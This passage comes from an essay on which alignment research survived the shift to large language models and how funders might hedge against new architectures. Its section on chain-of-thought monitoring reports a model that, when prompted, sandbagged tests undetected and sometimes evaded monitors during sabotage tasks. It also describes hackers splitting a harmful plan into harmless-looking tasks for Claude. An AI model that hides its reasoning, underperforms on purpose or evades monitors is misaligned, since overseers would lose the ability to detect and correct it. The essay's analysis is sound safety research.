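Finding more shifts would help more than adding agendas within one shift. When ρ is 0.5, doubling the number of agendas in one shift from 12 to 24 would raise the effective number only from 1.8 to 1.9, while having 12 agendas in each of two unrelated shifts would raise it to 3.7. The candidates in the table are therefore useful mainly to the extent that they are unrelated to the LLM shift.

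| Transition | Separate from the LLM shift | Alignment agendas to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Language research displaced by pretrained models, from 2018 | No | Few |
| Hand-written rules to statistics, around the 1990s | Yes | Almost none |
| Designed features to deep networks, in the 2010s | Mostly | Almost none |
| Chatbots to reasoning models, from 2024 | Partly | Many |

None of these transitions is both a fully separate event and one that many alignment agendas went through.

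The shift to LLMs affected natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, most abruptly. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history in 2025. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research, whereas a rival's work usually eliminates only one project. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen, however, thinks the field's underlying principle, learning from a large amount of text to do something else, has been the same since about 2013.

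Many lines of NLP research clearly faded, and including them would help to correct a list of alignment agendas drawn up from memory. But they faded because of the same shift to large language models, so they add more agendas to the comparison, not a second shift. Many NLP problems also disappeared because language models solved them, whereas someone choosing a hedge has to worry about problems that remain.

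Some researchers also moved from NLP to alignment. Julian Michael, who was a doctoral student in NLP when BERT came out, told Quanta, "I'm an AI alignment researcher now." He and Samuel Bowman, whom Quanta also interviewed, worked on the 2023 debate experiment with human debaters. The shift may therefore have helped debate research partly by making other work less attractive to the people who went on to study debate.

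*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period. It draws on interviews with 26 NLP researchers, who described a series of changes since the mid-1980s, from hand-written rules to statistics, then to neural networks and then to pretrained models. After each change, researchers first applied the new method to every task they could find. When the easy results ran out, more of them turned to its flaws and to questions such as interpretability. Someone who judged interpretability during the first phase might therefore have concluded too early that it had little future.

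The interviews also describe how neural networks faded and came back. Some participants said the field neglected them until about 2011 because funders wanted good benchmark scores immediately. Others thought the benchmarks had helped the field abandon elegant methods that worked badly. Participants also said researchers tend to use whatever method the available software makes easy, so convenience is another possible confounder.

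The interviews have a serious gap as evidence about survival, though. Gururaja and colleagues required participants to have at least three publications, and they acknowledge that these participants had succeeded and stayed in the field. The researchers most likely to be missing are those who left because their subject disappeared.

### The move to neural machine translation

The best-documented separate case is machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) begins with a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, who showed that his system improved with every doubling of its training text. His statistical system translated phrase by phrase, using frequencies counted in existing texts, and for about a decade researchers improved such systems by adding data. Graphics processors then made it practical to train large neural networks. Neural systems swept the field's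 annual competition within two years, Google Translate switched to them in 2016, and research on statistical translation soon faded.

Researchers in the statistical period worked hard to add grammar and meaning to their models, but Saphra and colleagues conclude that this work produced no lasting inventions. Two neural ideas that had attracted little interest, one from 1997 and one from 2006, became important once hardware was powerful enough. Many researchers continued to have successful careers even though their early subjects are now forgotten, which is another reason not to judge whether an idea lasted by whether the researcher's career did.

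Findings about the difficulty of judging translations have held up much better. When people compared translations in pairs, their choices often didn't produce a consistent ranking. Translation systems also tended to produce fluent sentences that departed from the original. Researchers now have the same trouble with language models. People who rate answers give too much weight to fluency and too little to accuracy, and models trained on the ratings learn the same bias.

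What people learned about comparing translations was still relevant after the underlying system had changed completely. This modestly supports the idea that research lasts when it requires only outputs that people can compare. But Saphra and colleagues explain the outcome mainly by a different trait, arguing that general methods that keep improving with more data and computing power win out over methods built on expert knowledge of language. The fate of the grammar-based models fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which trait mattered.

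The translation case also differs from alignment in ways that limit the comparison. Translation researchers agreed fairly well on the goal and held yearly competitions to measure progress. They could also check a translation against the original, whereas some alignment research concerns systems whose work nobody can check. Saphra and colleagues also selected their lessons in hindsight, partly to encourage researchers who felt that language models had left them with nothing to do. They didn't list the research of 2013 and count what was left in 2017, though someone still could, because the field's papers and competition results are public.

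Earlier transitions provide even less evidence. When statistical methods replaced hand-written rules, alignment research consisted of scattered speculation about machines that nobody could build. The field was only starting to organise itself during the deep-learning transition of the 2010s, and agent foundations is the main agenda one could follow through that period. Because that work made few assumptions about how developers would build AI, surviving the transition was not a demanding test.

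Another option is to count smaller changes. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows individual language tasks, such as extracting events from a text, from 2012 to 2021 and records when researchers began to solve a task in a new way. Counting these changes would provide many more cases than counting field-wide shifts. But the changes became more frequent after pretrained models appeared, so many of them probably have the same cause, and the design effect again reduces the number of independent cases. A new way of solving a task also doesn't mean that the old one died out.

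### Reasoning models and chain-of-thought monitoring

The move to reasoning models, which began in 2024, is the only later transition that a full-sized alignment field has gone through. It was much smaller than the LLM shift, because reasoning models are still language models, and it is too recent to show which research will last. Counting it as a second success for RLHF would raise the average in the table above from 0.67 to 0.75, but would treat a minor change as equal to a major one.

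Chain-of-thought monitoring is useful here mainly as a case that people can follow while it is happening. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. The monitor, a person or another AI system, checks those steps for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a test. The method became possible because developers had started to train models that reason at length in ordinary language.

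Researchers recognised early that this might not last. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a mid-2025 paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile". The case is more useful than most because they identified the weakness before the outcome was known.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

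Chain-of-thought monitoring hasn't failed completely. OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning, and it found no evidence that the model hides a second line of thought inside innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its chain of thought.

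A change of architecture could weaken the method further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI's overview does not attribute Astra's reduced monitorability to looping. Astra is also more capable than Sol, which could be enough to explain its greater control over what it writes.

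Chain-of-thought monitoring complicates the claim that research lasts if it doesn't depend on a model's internals. A monitor reads text and needs no access to the network's parameters, so in 2025 someone could reasonably have put this method in the same category as debate and RLHF. But it works only if the text reveals enough of the computation behind the answer, which depends on the model's internals. That dependence was already causing trouble two years after reasoning models appeared. An investigator who records the traits of a method should therefore ask what has to be true of a model for the method to work, as well as what access it requires.

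Chain-of-thought monitoring offers limited evidence about which research survives a shift. It arose from the move to reasoning models, so the next shift will be the first to test whether it lasts.

### Testing a causal story inside one case

If more cases are hard to find, an investigator can look more closely at the one available. Political scientists often have to do this, for example when they ask why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after 1945. They use process tracing, which tests an explanation against detailed evidence about how events unfolded. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes several tests, two of which are especially useful here.

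A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Failing the test rules out the explanation, but passing doesn't prove it. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly.

Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a stable boy is drugged and a racehorse's trainer, John Straker, is found dead. One suspect, Simpson, was carrying a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon. Carrying a possible weapon is a hoop test, which Simpson has to pass to remain a suspect, but plenty of innocent people carry heavy sticks. The drug was in a curry that a maid had brought to the stable from Straker's house. Collier treats this as a smoking gun for the theory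 that the plot began in Straker's household.

Probabilities make the difference clearer. The numbers here are invented:

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of the evidence if it is false | 60% | 2% |
| Effect of finding it | 1.6 to 1 in favour | 10 to 1 in favour |
| Effect of not finding it | 8 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 against |

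One could argue that debate lasted because it doesn't depend on model internals. Here, "lasted" has to mean that people kept studying debate, since developers rarely train models with it.

For a hoop test, an investigator could ask whether researchers could move debate to new kinds of models without redesigning it around each model's internals. If every architecture had needed a new version of the protocol, the claim would be false. Debate passes, because researchers moved it from programs that revealed pixels to language models that argued about stories, and they did not need to look inside either one.

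Debate would probably have passed this test even if the claim were false, so its passing is only weak evidence for the claim. People might have continued to study debate because language models could now argue, or because Geoffrey Irving kept working on it wherever he worked. Both explanations are compatible with a protocol that ignores internals. The invented figure of 60 percent may be too low here, in which case passing is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

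Smoking-gun evidence would have to connect the trait to a decision. Suppose a team changed to a model with a different architecture between 2018 and 2022 and found that its tools for studying the old model's internals no longer worked. If a planning document from the time showed that the team then put its effort into debate for that reason, the other explanations could not easily account for it. If debate had lasted only because Irving kept working on it, for instance, nobody would have had a reason to write such a document.

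Nobody appears to have published a document of this kind, or to have searched for one. An investigator could look in planning documents at OpenAI and DeepMind and in grant applications from the same years. Finding nothing in a few archives would be only weak evidence against the claim, because most teams don't record their reasons in that much detail. The investigator would also have to check that any stated reason was the real one, since it could have been written to satisfy reviewers, as happens with papers.

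Collier also mentions evidence from side effects that an explanation predicts outside the main story. The lame sheep in "Silver Blaze" are an example, because Straker had practised on them before trying to injure the horse. If not depending on model internals helped debate last, it should also have helped amplification, which shares the trait and came from some of the same people. An investigator could check this by tracing amplification over the same years. If it faded while its problem was still open, the trait was not enough to keep an agenda going.

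Interpretability depends on model internals more than any other agenda does, yet it grew enormously after the shift. So an agenda can last even if it depends on model internals, although not depending on them may still have helped research on debate last.

Collier warns that investigators using process tracing can disagree about which test a piece of evidence belongs to. For example, Simpson's timid manner rules him out if a timid man could never commit a savage murder, but only makes his guilt less likely if a timid man occasionally might. Process tracing also handles causes that only make an outcome more likely less well than statistics does, and the proposed trait is such a cause.

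Even finding a smoking gun would explain only why debate lasted through this shift, and there would still be only one shift to study. But it could identify the conditions under which the trait helped, and people could then check whether a new architecture still meets them. For debate, one condition is that the systems can argue in a form that a human judge can follow.

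## Using the episode to choose research that hedges against a new architecture

Suppose a funder wants to support research that will keep its value if language models stop being the main route to general AI, and is choosing between interpretability and oversight protocols such as debate. How the two fared during the shift to LLMs gives little evidence about which is the better hedge.

### Debate and interpretability as hedges

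Researchers still study both debate and interpretability after the shift to large language models, and the number of published interpretability papers has grown many times over. We would not expect this if research lasted better when it didn't depend on a model's internals, because interpretability requires access to them and debate does not.

With invented numbers, suppose that if the trait matters, an agenda with it has an 80 percent chance of lasting and an agenda without it has a 40 percent chance. If the trait doesn't matter, every agenda has a 60 percent chance. The probability that debate, which has the trait, and interpretability, which lacks it, both last is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if the trait matters and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it doesn't. A funder who started out 50 percent confident that the trait matters should drop to 47 percent. On a stricter measure, under which developers must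 use the method, debate failed. If interpretability's partial success counts as lasting, the two probabilities become 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the funder should drop to 25 percent.

The agendas differ more in what survived. Some results carry over unchanged, while in other cases researchers keep only a question or a skill and rebuild everything else.

| | Carried over unchanged | Rebuilt for language models |
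|---|---|---|
| Debate | The basic protocol and the 2018 proof | The experiments, with stories and quotations in place of pixels |
| Interpretability | The question, and the habit of looking for features and the connections between them | Most of the tools, and every finding about a particular network |

Rebuilding interpretability for transformers took years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the modern search for circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a task) to work by Olah and colleagues on image networks. Researchers then developed many of today's techniques specifically for the parts of a transformer. By mid-2024, about four years after GPT-3, they could extract features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activity into simpler pieces.

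A funder may not have four years next time. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the computing power to train a full-sized version of a new architecture soon after someone invents it. Interpretability researchers might still be rebuilding their tools when the new systems become dangerous, although AI assistants could speed up their work.

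The episode can guide what to fund within an agenda as well as which agenda to choose. The parts of interpretability that lasted were largely researchers' knowledge. A funder who wants interpretability as a hedge should therefore pay for researchers who can rebuild tools quickly, and for software that works on many kinds of network, before paying for a detailed analysis of one current model. Debate has a different weakness because it needs systems that can argue well, and a new architecture could make researchers wait for those again.

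### How far one survival record should move a funder

The funder might instead consider the narrower trait that RLHF has, which is that it needs only outputs people can compare. RLHF lasted. How much that should change the funder's mind depends on how likely it was to last anyway:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the trait helps / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

If someone starts out 50 percent confident that the trait helps research last, their odds are 1:1. If RLHF had an 80 percent chance of lasting with the trait's help and 20 percent without it, the fact that it lasted raises those odds to 4:1, or 80 percent. But RLHF also had unusually able researchers and a company that wanted a better product. If these gave it a 60 percent chance even without the trait's help, the odds rise only to 4:3, or 57 percent. On the same figures, someone who started at 20 percent would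 reach 25 percent.

The funder also has to allow for the next change being unlike the last one. In that case RLHF's record carries no information about it, and belief should go back to 50 percent. If s is the chance that the next change resembles the LLM shift in the ways that matter, the belief that the trait will help next time is

s × (updated belief) + (1 − s) × 0.5

| Chance that the next change is similar | Belief if RLHF had a 20% chance without the trait's help | Belief if it had a 60% chance |
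|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 57% |
| 50% | 65% | 54% |
| 20% | 56% | 51% |

(Someone who thinks the trait can't help at all in a different kind of change should have started lower. With s at one half, that person would go from 25 percent to 29, a rise of the same size as from 50 to 54.)

A rise from 50 to 54 percent in the probability that a trait helps should hardly affect a budget. Suppose a project with the trait is worth three units after the next change in architecture if the trait helps and one unit if it doesn't. The rise increases the project's expected value from 2.00 to 2.08 units. Most funders' uncertainty about the quality of a given team is far larger than that difference.

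### Whether research on language models will transfer

Because the record of which research survived settles so little, the funder has to consider arguments about whether work will transfer to a new architecture. The most pessimistic comes from a commenter on *So you want to make marginal progress*, a LessWrong post about choosing research before anyone knows what will solve the main problem. The commenter considers it "extremely obvious and very overdetermined" that a shift will invalidate current work some time before superintelligence. They argue that if today's approach can't solve some central problem, a different approach will have to, and progress on the old approach's smaller problems probably won't carry over. They also doubt that a computer the size of Jupiter would run neural networks or think in strings of English.

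The participant was answering Ryan Greenblatt, who had written that most work in medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess consists of improving many small parts that fit together. Greenblatt accepted that shifts sometimes make earlier work obsolete, but said this is uncommon in many fields, and he doesn't think such a shift has to happen before AI systems replace human researchers. He later added that developers could stay with deep learning because the safety tools fit it, even if another method were more competitive. He agreed that a Jupiter-sized computer would very likely use something other than deep learning.

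RLHF is a counterexample to the strict version of the pessimistic argument, because researchers built it to solve one part of the problem of training game-playing agents and it carried over to language models. The pessimist could answer that language models haven't solved the central problem either, so the LLM shift wasn't the kind of shift the argument is about. That answer is consistent, but it means the episode doesn't support the prediction. Even if a shift is certain to come before superintelligence, it could come well after a five-year grant ends.

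A mechanical engineer in the same thread describes robotics as a series of bottlenecks. Gearboxes once held the field back, then motors and processors, and now mostly machine vision and batteries. Earlier work kept its value as each bottleneck was solved, because a robot with excellent vision still needs a gearbox. The comparison applies to alignment only if its parts fit together as well as a robot's do, which nobody has shown.

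Other researchers argue that most alignment work on language models would be useful even if the first dangerous AI is something else. They expect to be able to repeat much of it on a new system. They could use tests for dangerous abilities unchanged if the tests measure only behaviour. They could also repeat experiments in which they train a model to have a hidden goal and then ask auditors to find it, as long as people can train the new system to do specific things. Language models could also help indirectly, by monitoring new systems or doing research on them.

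People who take this view make several exceptions. Research on chains of thought needs a system that reasons in readable text. New systems might also generalise differently, so a questionnaire that detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about the new systems. And better-aligned language models might speed up the development of their successors.

These exceptions are larger than they look. Someone who repeats an experiment on a new architecture can reuse the design but needs a new result, and the old result may have been what the funder paid for. A tested design is still useful, because thinking of a good experiment is often harder than running it. The argument also assumes that the new systems won't be far more capable than humans, because behavioural tests would be much less reliable on a system that could recognise them and behave well because it was being tested.

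The indirect route could also fail because a badly aligned system could split a harmful plan into harmless-looking tasks and give them to well-aligned language models. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes hackers doing this in an espionage campaign, where Anthropic's model Claude carried out small tasks that didn't reveal their purpose. As a partial remedy, the post suggests that aligning whatever coordinates the tasks would help most, since the coordinator probably needs access to the whole plan. But if the coordinator is the new kind of system, aligning it is the original problem.

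A third position is that the relevant category is broader than language models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the current paradigm as using more computation and data, turning them into ability through learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. It assumes this paradigm will continue, and argues that any system built by learning and search will need an accurate signal of whether its actions are good. Oversight research would therefore remain relevant to any architecture of this kind.

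Under this definition, the field never left the paradigm between 2018 and 2022, since the document cites both GPT-3 and DeepMind's Go program as examples of it. The survival of RLHF or debate is therefore no evidence about what would last if the field did leave. The document acknowledges that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate after such a change, but considers one unlikely before about 2030 because the current approach has most of the money and expertise and no mature competitor.

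The broader category of learned systems makes the prediction safer but less useful for choosing between debate and interpretability, since both apply to such systems. Some other safety measures require even fewer assumptions about the AI. For example, restricting which files and networks it can reach requires only that it be a program running on a computer.

### Disagreement about whether language models lead to general AI

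The value of any hedge depends on how likely language models are to lead to general AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI not to differ radically from GPT-4, and four expected it to be quite different. Nobody from MIRI took part, and the interviews predate reasoning models, so these counts are a rough guide to opinion at the time.

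Daniel Filan, one of the four, thought the field might be repeating a mistake. People had expected general AI to look like AlphaGo when AlphaGo was the exciting result, and now they expected it to look like a language model. He guessed general AI would be about as different from language models as they are from AlphaGo. Greenblatt thought models would probably need a more recurrent design to reason in something other than words. The looped layers that Fortune reported in GPT-6 Astra are a step in that direction.

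The sceptics also disagree with one another about what comes next. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. LeCun's forecast implies a change about as large as the LLM shift, so a funder who agrees with him can give some weight to which research lasted through that shift. Marcus's forecast implies a larger change, so that record is a worse guide to it. In the interviews, three of the four people who discussed the question expected the first human-level AI to be some kind of neural network. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, gave a 60 to 80 percent chance that it will consist mainly of deep learning.

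A funder doesn't need to settle this dispute. A commenter under *So you want to make marginal progress* argued that someone who gives one route a 65 percent chance can reasonably work as if it will be the right one, as long as they keep checking. Another participant agreed, but said the hard case is when nobody knows what the options are. Two of the seven interviewees who expected human-level AI to resemble language models would concentrate on language models regardless of how likely that route is, because those are the systems researchers can study now.

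The value of a hedge depends on how much another grant would help in each case. If language models have a 65 percent chance of being the route, a grant that helps only on some other route has to do about 1.9 times as much good there (0.65/0.35) to match a grant that helps only with language models. That is plausible, because thousands of people already work on language models, and one more team might matter much more on a route that almost nobody has prepared for. But the 35 percent covers many different architectures, and the grant has to help with the one that actually comes.

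### Listing assumptions and testing them on other designs

Researchers can directly examine a method's chances of surviving a new architecture by listing the properties a system must have for the method to work, then looking for existing systems that lack any of them.

| Method | What has to be true | Where it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The system can argue in a form a judge can follow, and lies are harder to defend than to refute | A system that produces only molecules or machine parts |
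| RLHF | People can tell which of two outputs is better | Plans whose effects take years to appear |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The written reasoning reveals enough of the computation | A model that does most of its reasoning before it writes |
| Linear probes | A weighted sum of the model's internal activity reveals what it knows | A program that stores knowledge as symbols |
| Activation patching | Changing one part doesn't send the computation down a different path | Mixture-of-experts models |
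| Tests that use the next word | One word is enough to represent the behaviour | Diffusion language models |

The last two rows come from problems that Barez and colleagues describe in existing systems, so neither problem needed a new route to general AI to arise. In activation patching, researchers change the activity of one component and see how the output changes. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of input to a few of a layer's small subnetworks, which number from 8 to more than 256. A change in an early layer can make later layers use different experts, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the output. A diffusion language model fills in words at many positions at once, so a test that checks whether the next word is "yes" or "no" doesn't apply directly.

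An assumption list can also be wrong, and a trial on a different design can check it. The 2018 essay that listed nine assumptions predicted that reward specification would lose its relevance if several of them failed, but reward specification became central instead.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three tools developed on transformers and tried them on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, whereas these models carry a compressed memory forward from word to word.

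The first was steering, in which researchers average a model's internal activity over examples of some behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the opposite, and add the difference to the model's activity while it runs. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering had little or no effect on some behaviours, such as flattery, in either model. It also worked through the recurrent models' compressed memory, which transformers don't have.

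Another tool, the tuned lens, translates the activity of a middle layer into the next word the model would predict at that point. The method depends on each layer adding a correction to a running total, as layers do in both transformers and the recurrent models. It also worked on the recurrent models, with predictions improving layer by layer.

For the last test, the team trained models to give wrong answers when the name "Bob" was in the prompt and right ones when "Alice" was. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity for Alice's easy questions, and tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to Bob's hard ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Six kinds of probe averaged 0.74 on Mamba and 0.70 on the transformer. (The main table gives one transformer score as 0.52, but this seems to be an error, since the results by task in the appendix average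 0.71.) On two of the eleven tasks, both involving arithmetic, the probes did no better than chance on either model.

This comparison is better evidence about probes than their survival through the LLM shift, because it changes the architecture while keeping model size and training text roughly constant. Probes also have a longer history than most interpretability tools, since researchers used them on image classifiers and older language networks before applying them to transformers. A funder who treats interpretability as a single candidate would miss the difference between probes, which have needed little change, and circuit methods, which Paulo and colleagues didn't test.

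*MambaLRP* (2024) is an intermediate case, in which part of an existing method carried over to a new architecture. The method distributes credit for a model's output backwards through the network to the parts of the input, under a rule that the total must stay the same at each step. *MambaLRP* keeps this rule but uses new calculations for Mamba, and it reports more faithful explanations than other methods gave. It needs access to a model's gradients, which a company may refuse to share.

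These trials are limited evidence about a new route to general AI. Nora Belrose, a co-author of the recurrent-model study, had helped to develop both the tuned lens and the experiment with Alice and Bob, so two of the three tools were applied to the new architectures with an inventor's help. The models were also small. More importantly, Mamba and RWKV learn to predict human text just as transformers do. The trials changed the network but not the source of the system's knowledge about people, and the change in that source was the biggest one for alignment in the shift to large language models.

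A harder trial would use a system that learned a subject without training on text about it. Researchers could take a program that taught itself Go and check whether probes can find what it has learned about a position. For debate, they could have two language models use the program's analysis to argue over which of two moves is better, then test whether a weak player chooses more accurately after hearing the debate than after hearing a single adviser. If not, debate may need systems that learned from human language.

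The assumption list also suggests how to divide the $10 million. Debate fails if people can't follow a system's arguments, while probes fail if nobody can read its internal activity, and these failures could easily occur in different systems. Suppose each agenda has a 50 percent chance of being useful after the next change if it gets all the money, and a 35 percent chance if it gets half. If their failures are independent, splitting the money gives a chance of 1 − 0.65², or 58 percent, that at least one is useful. Splitting is worse if the same cause would defeat both, such as a system so advanced that people can understand neither its arguments nor its internals. For less extreme changes, funding both seems the better hedge, with a small part of the money going to trials that could show that one is a poor bet.

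### A record to complete before the next shift

The shift to LLMs is hard to learn from partly because nobody wrote down in 2018 what would count as success. A funder can avoid this problem next time by filling in a form for each method now. The entries below are for one kind of probe, and the thresholds are suggestions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Closing date | 31 December 2026 |
| Source list | The methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* |
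| Item | Linear probes that find the right answer in a model's activity when its output is wrong |
| Problem | Learning what a system knows when people can't check its answers |
| Assumptions | People can record the internal activity; a weighted sum of it reveals the answer; some questions have known answers |
| Traits | Needs internals: yes. Needs a transformer: no. Needs the system to explain itself in words: no |
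| Trials so far | Mamba, 0.74; similar transformer, 0.70 |
| Not outsiders | The authors of the Alice-and-Bob experiments and their colleagues |
| What counts as a shift | Most of the ten best general systems, on a ranking named in advance, are not transformers pretrained on text |
| The method lasts if | An outside group scores 0.70 or more on a new system after only retraining the probes |
| The problem lasts if | Outsiders publish at least five papers on it in a year, using any method |
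| It reduced risk if | A developer delays or changes a system because of what probes found |
| Judging dates | Two, six and twelve years after the shift |
| Judges | Three researchers with no stake in interpretability or its rivals |
| Forecast | 60 percent that the method lasts, judged at six years |

Two people should code the traits separately, using only documents from before the closing date, and their disagreements should stay in the record. The judges should see the evidence of survival but not the trait codes, so that they can't favour a theory when a verdict is in doubt. The funder should also record each method's staff and budget now, because they will be much harder to reconstruct later.

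The 60 percent forecast is a guess based on the Mamba result and the view that the next systems will probably still be neural networks. I lowered it to allow for the chance that their knowledge takes a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. Several people should make forecasts independently. If the method fails when most of them expected it to last, they will learn something about their reasoning as well as about probes.

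One row can't show which traits matter. The list needs rows with the same fields for debate, sparse autoencoders and chain-of-thought monitoring, and it needs to include methods that the funder finds unpromising as well as its favourites. It also needs a date for judging every item if no clear shift occurs, perhaps the end of 2032, because developers may replace the parts of a transformer one at a time, without any point at which everyone agrees that the architecture has changed.
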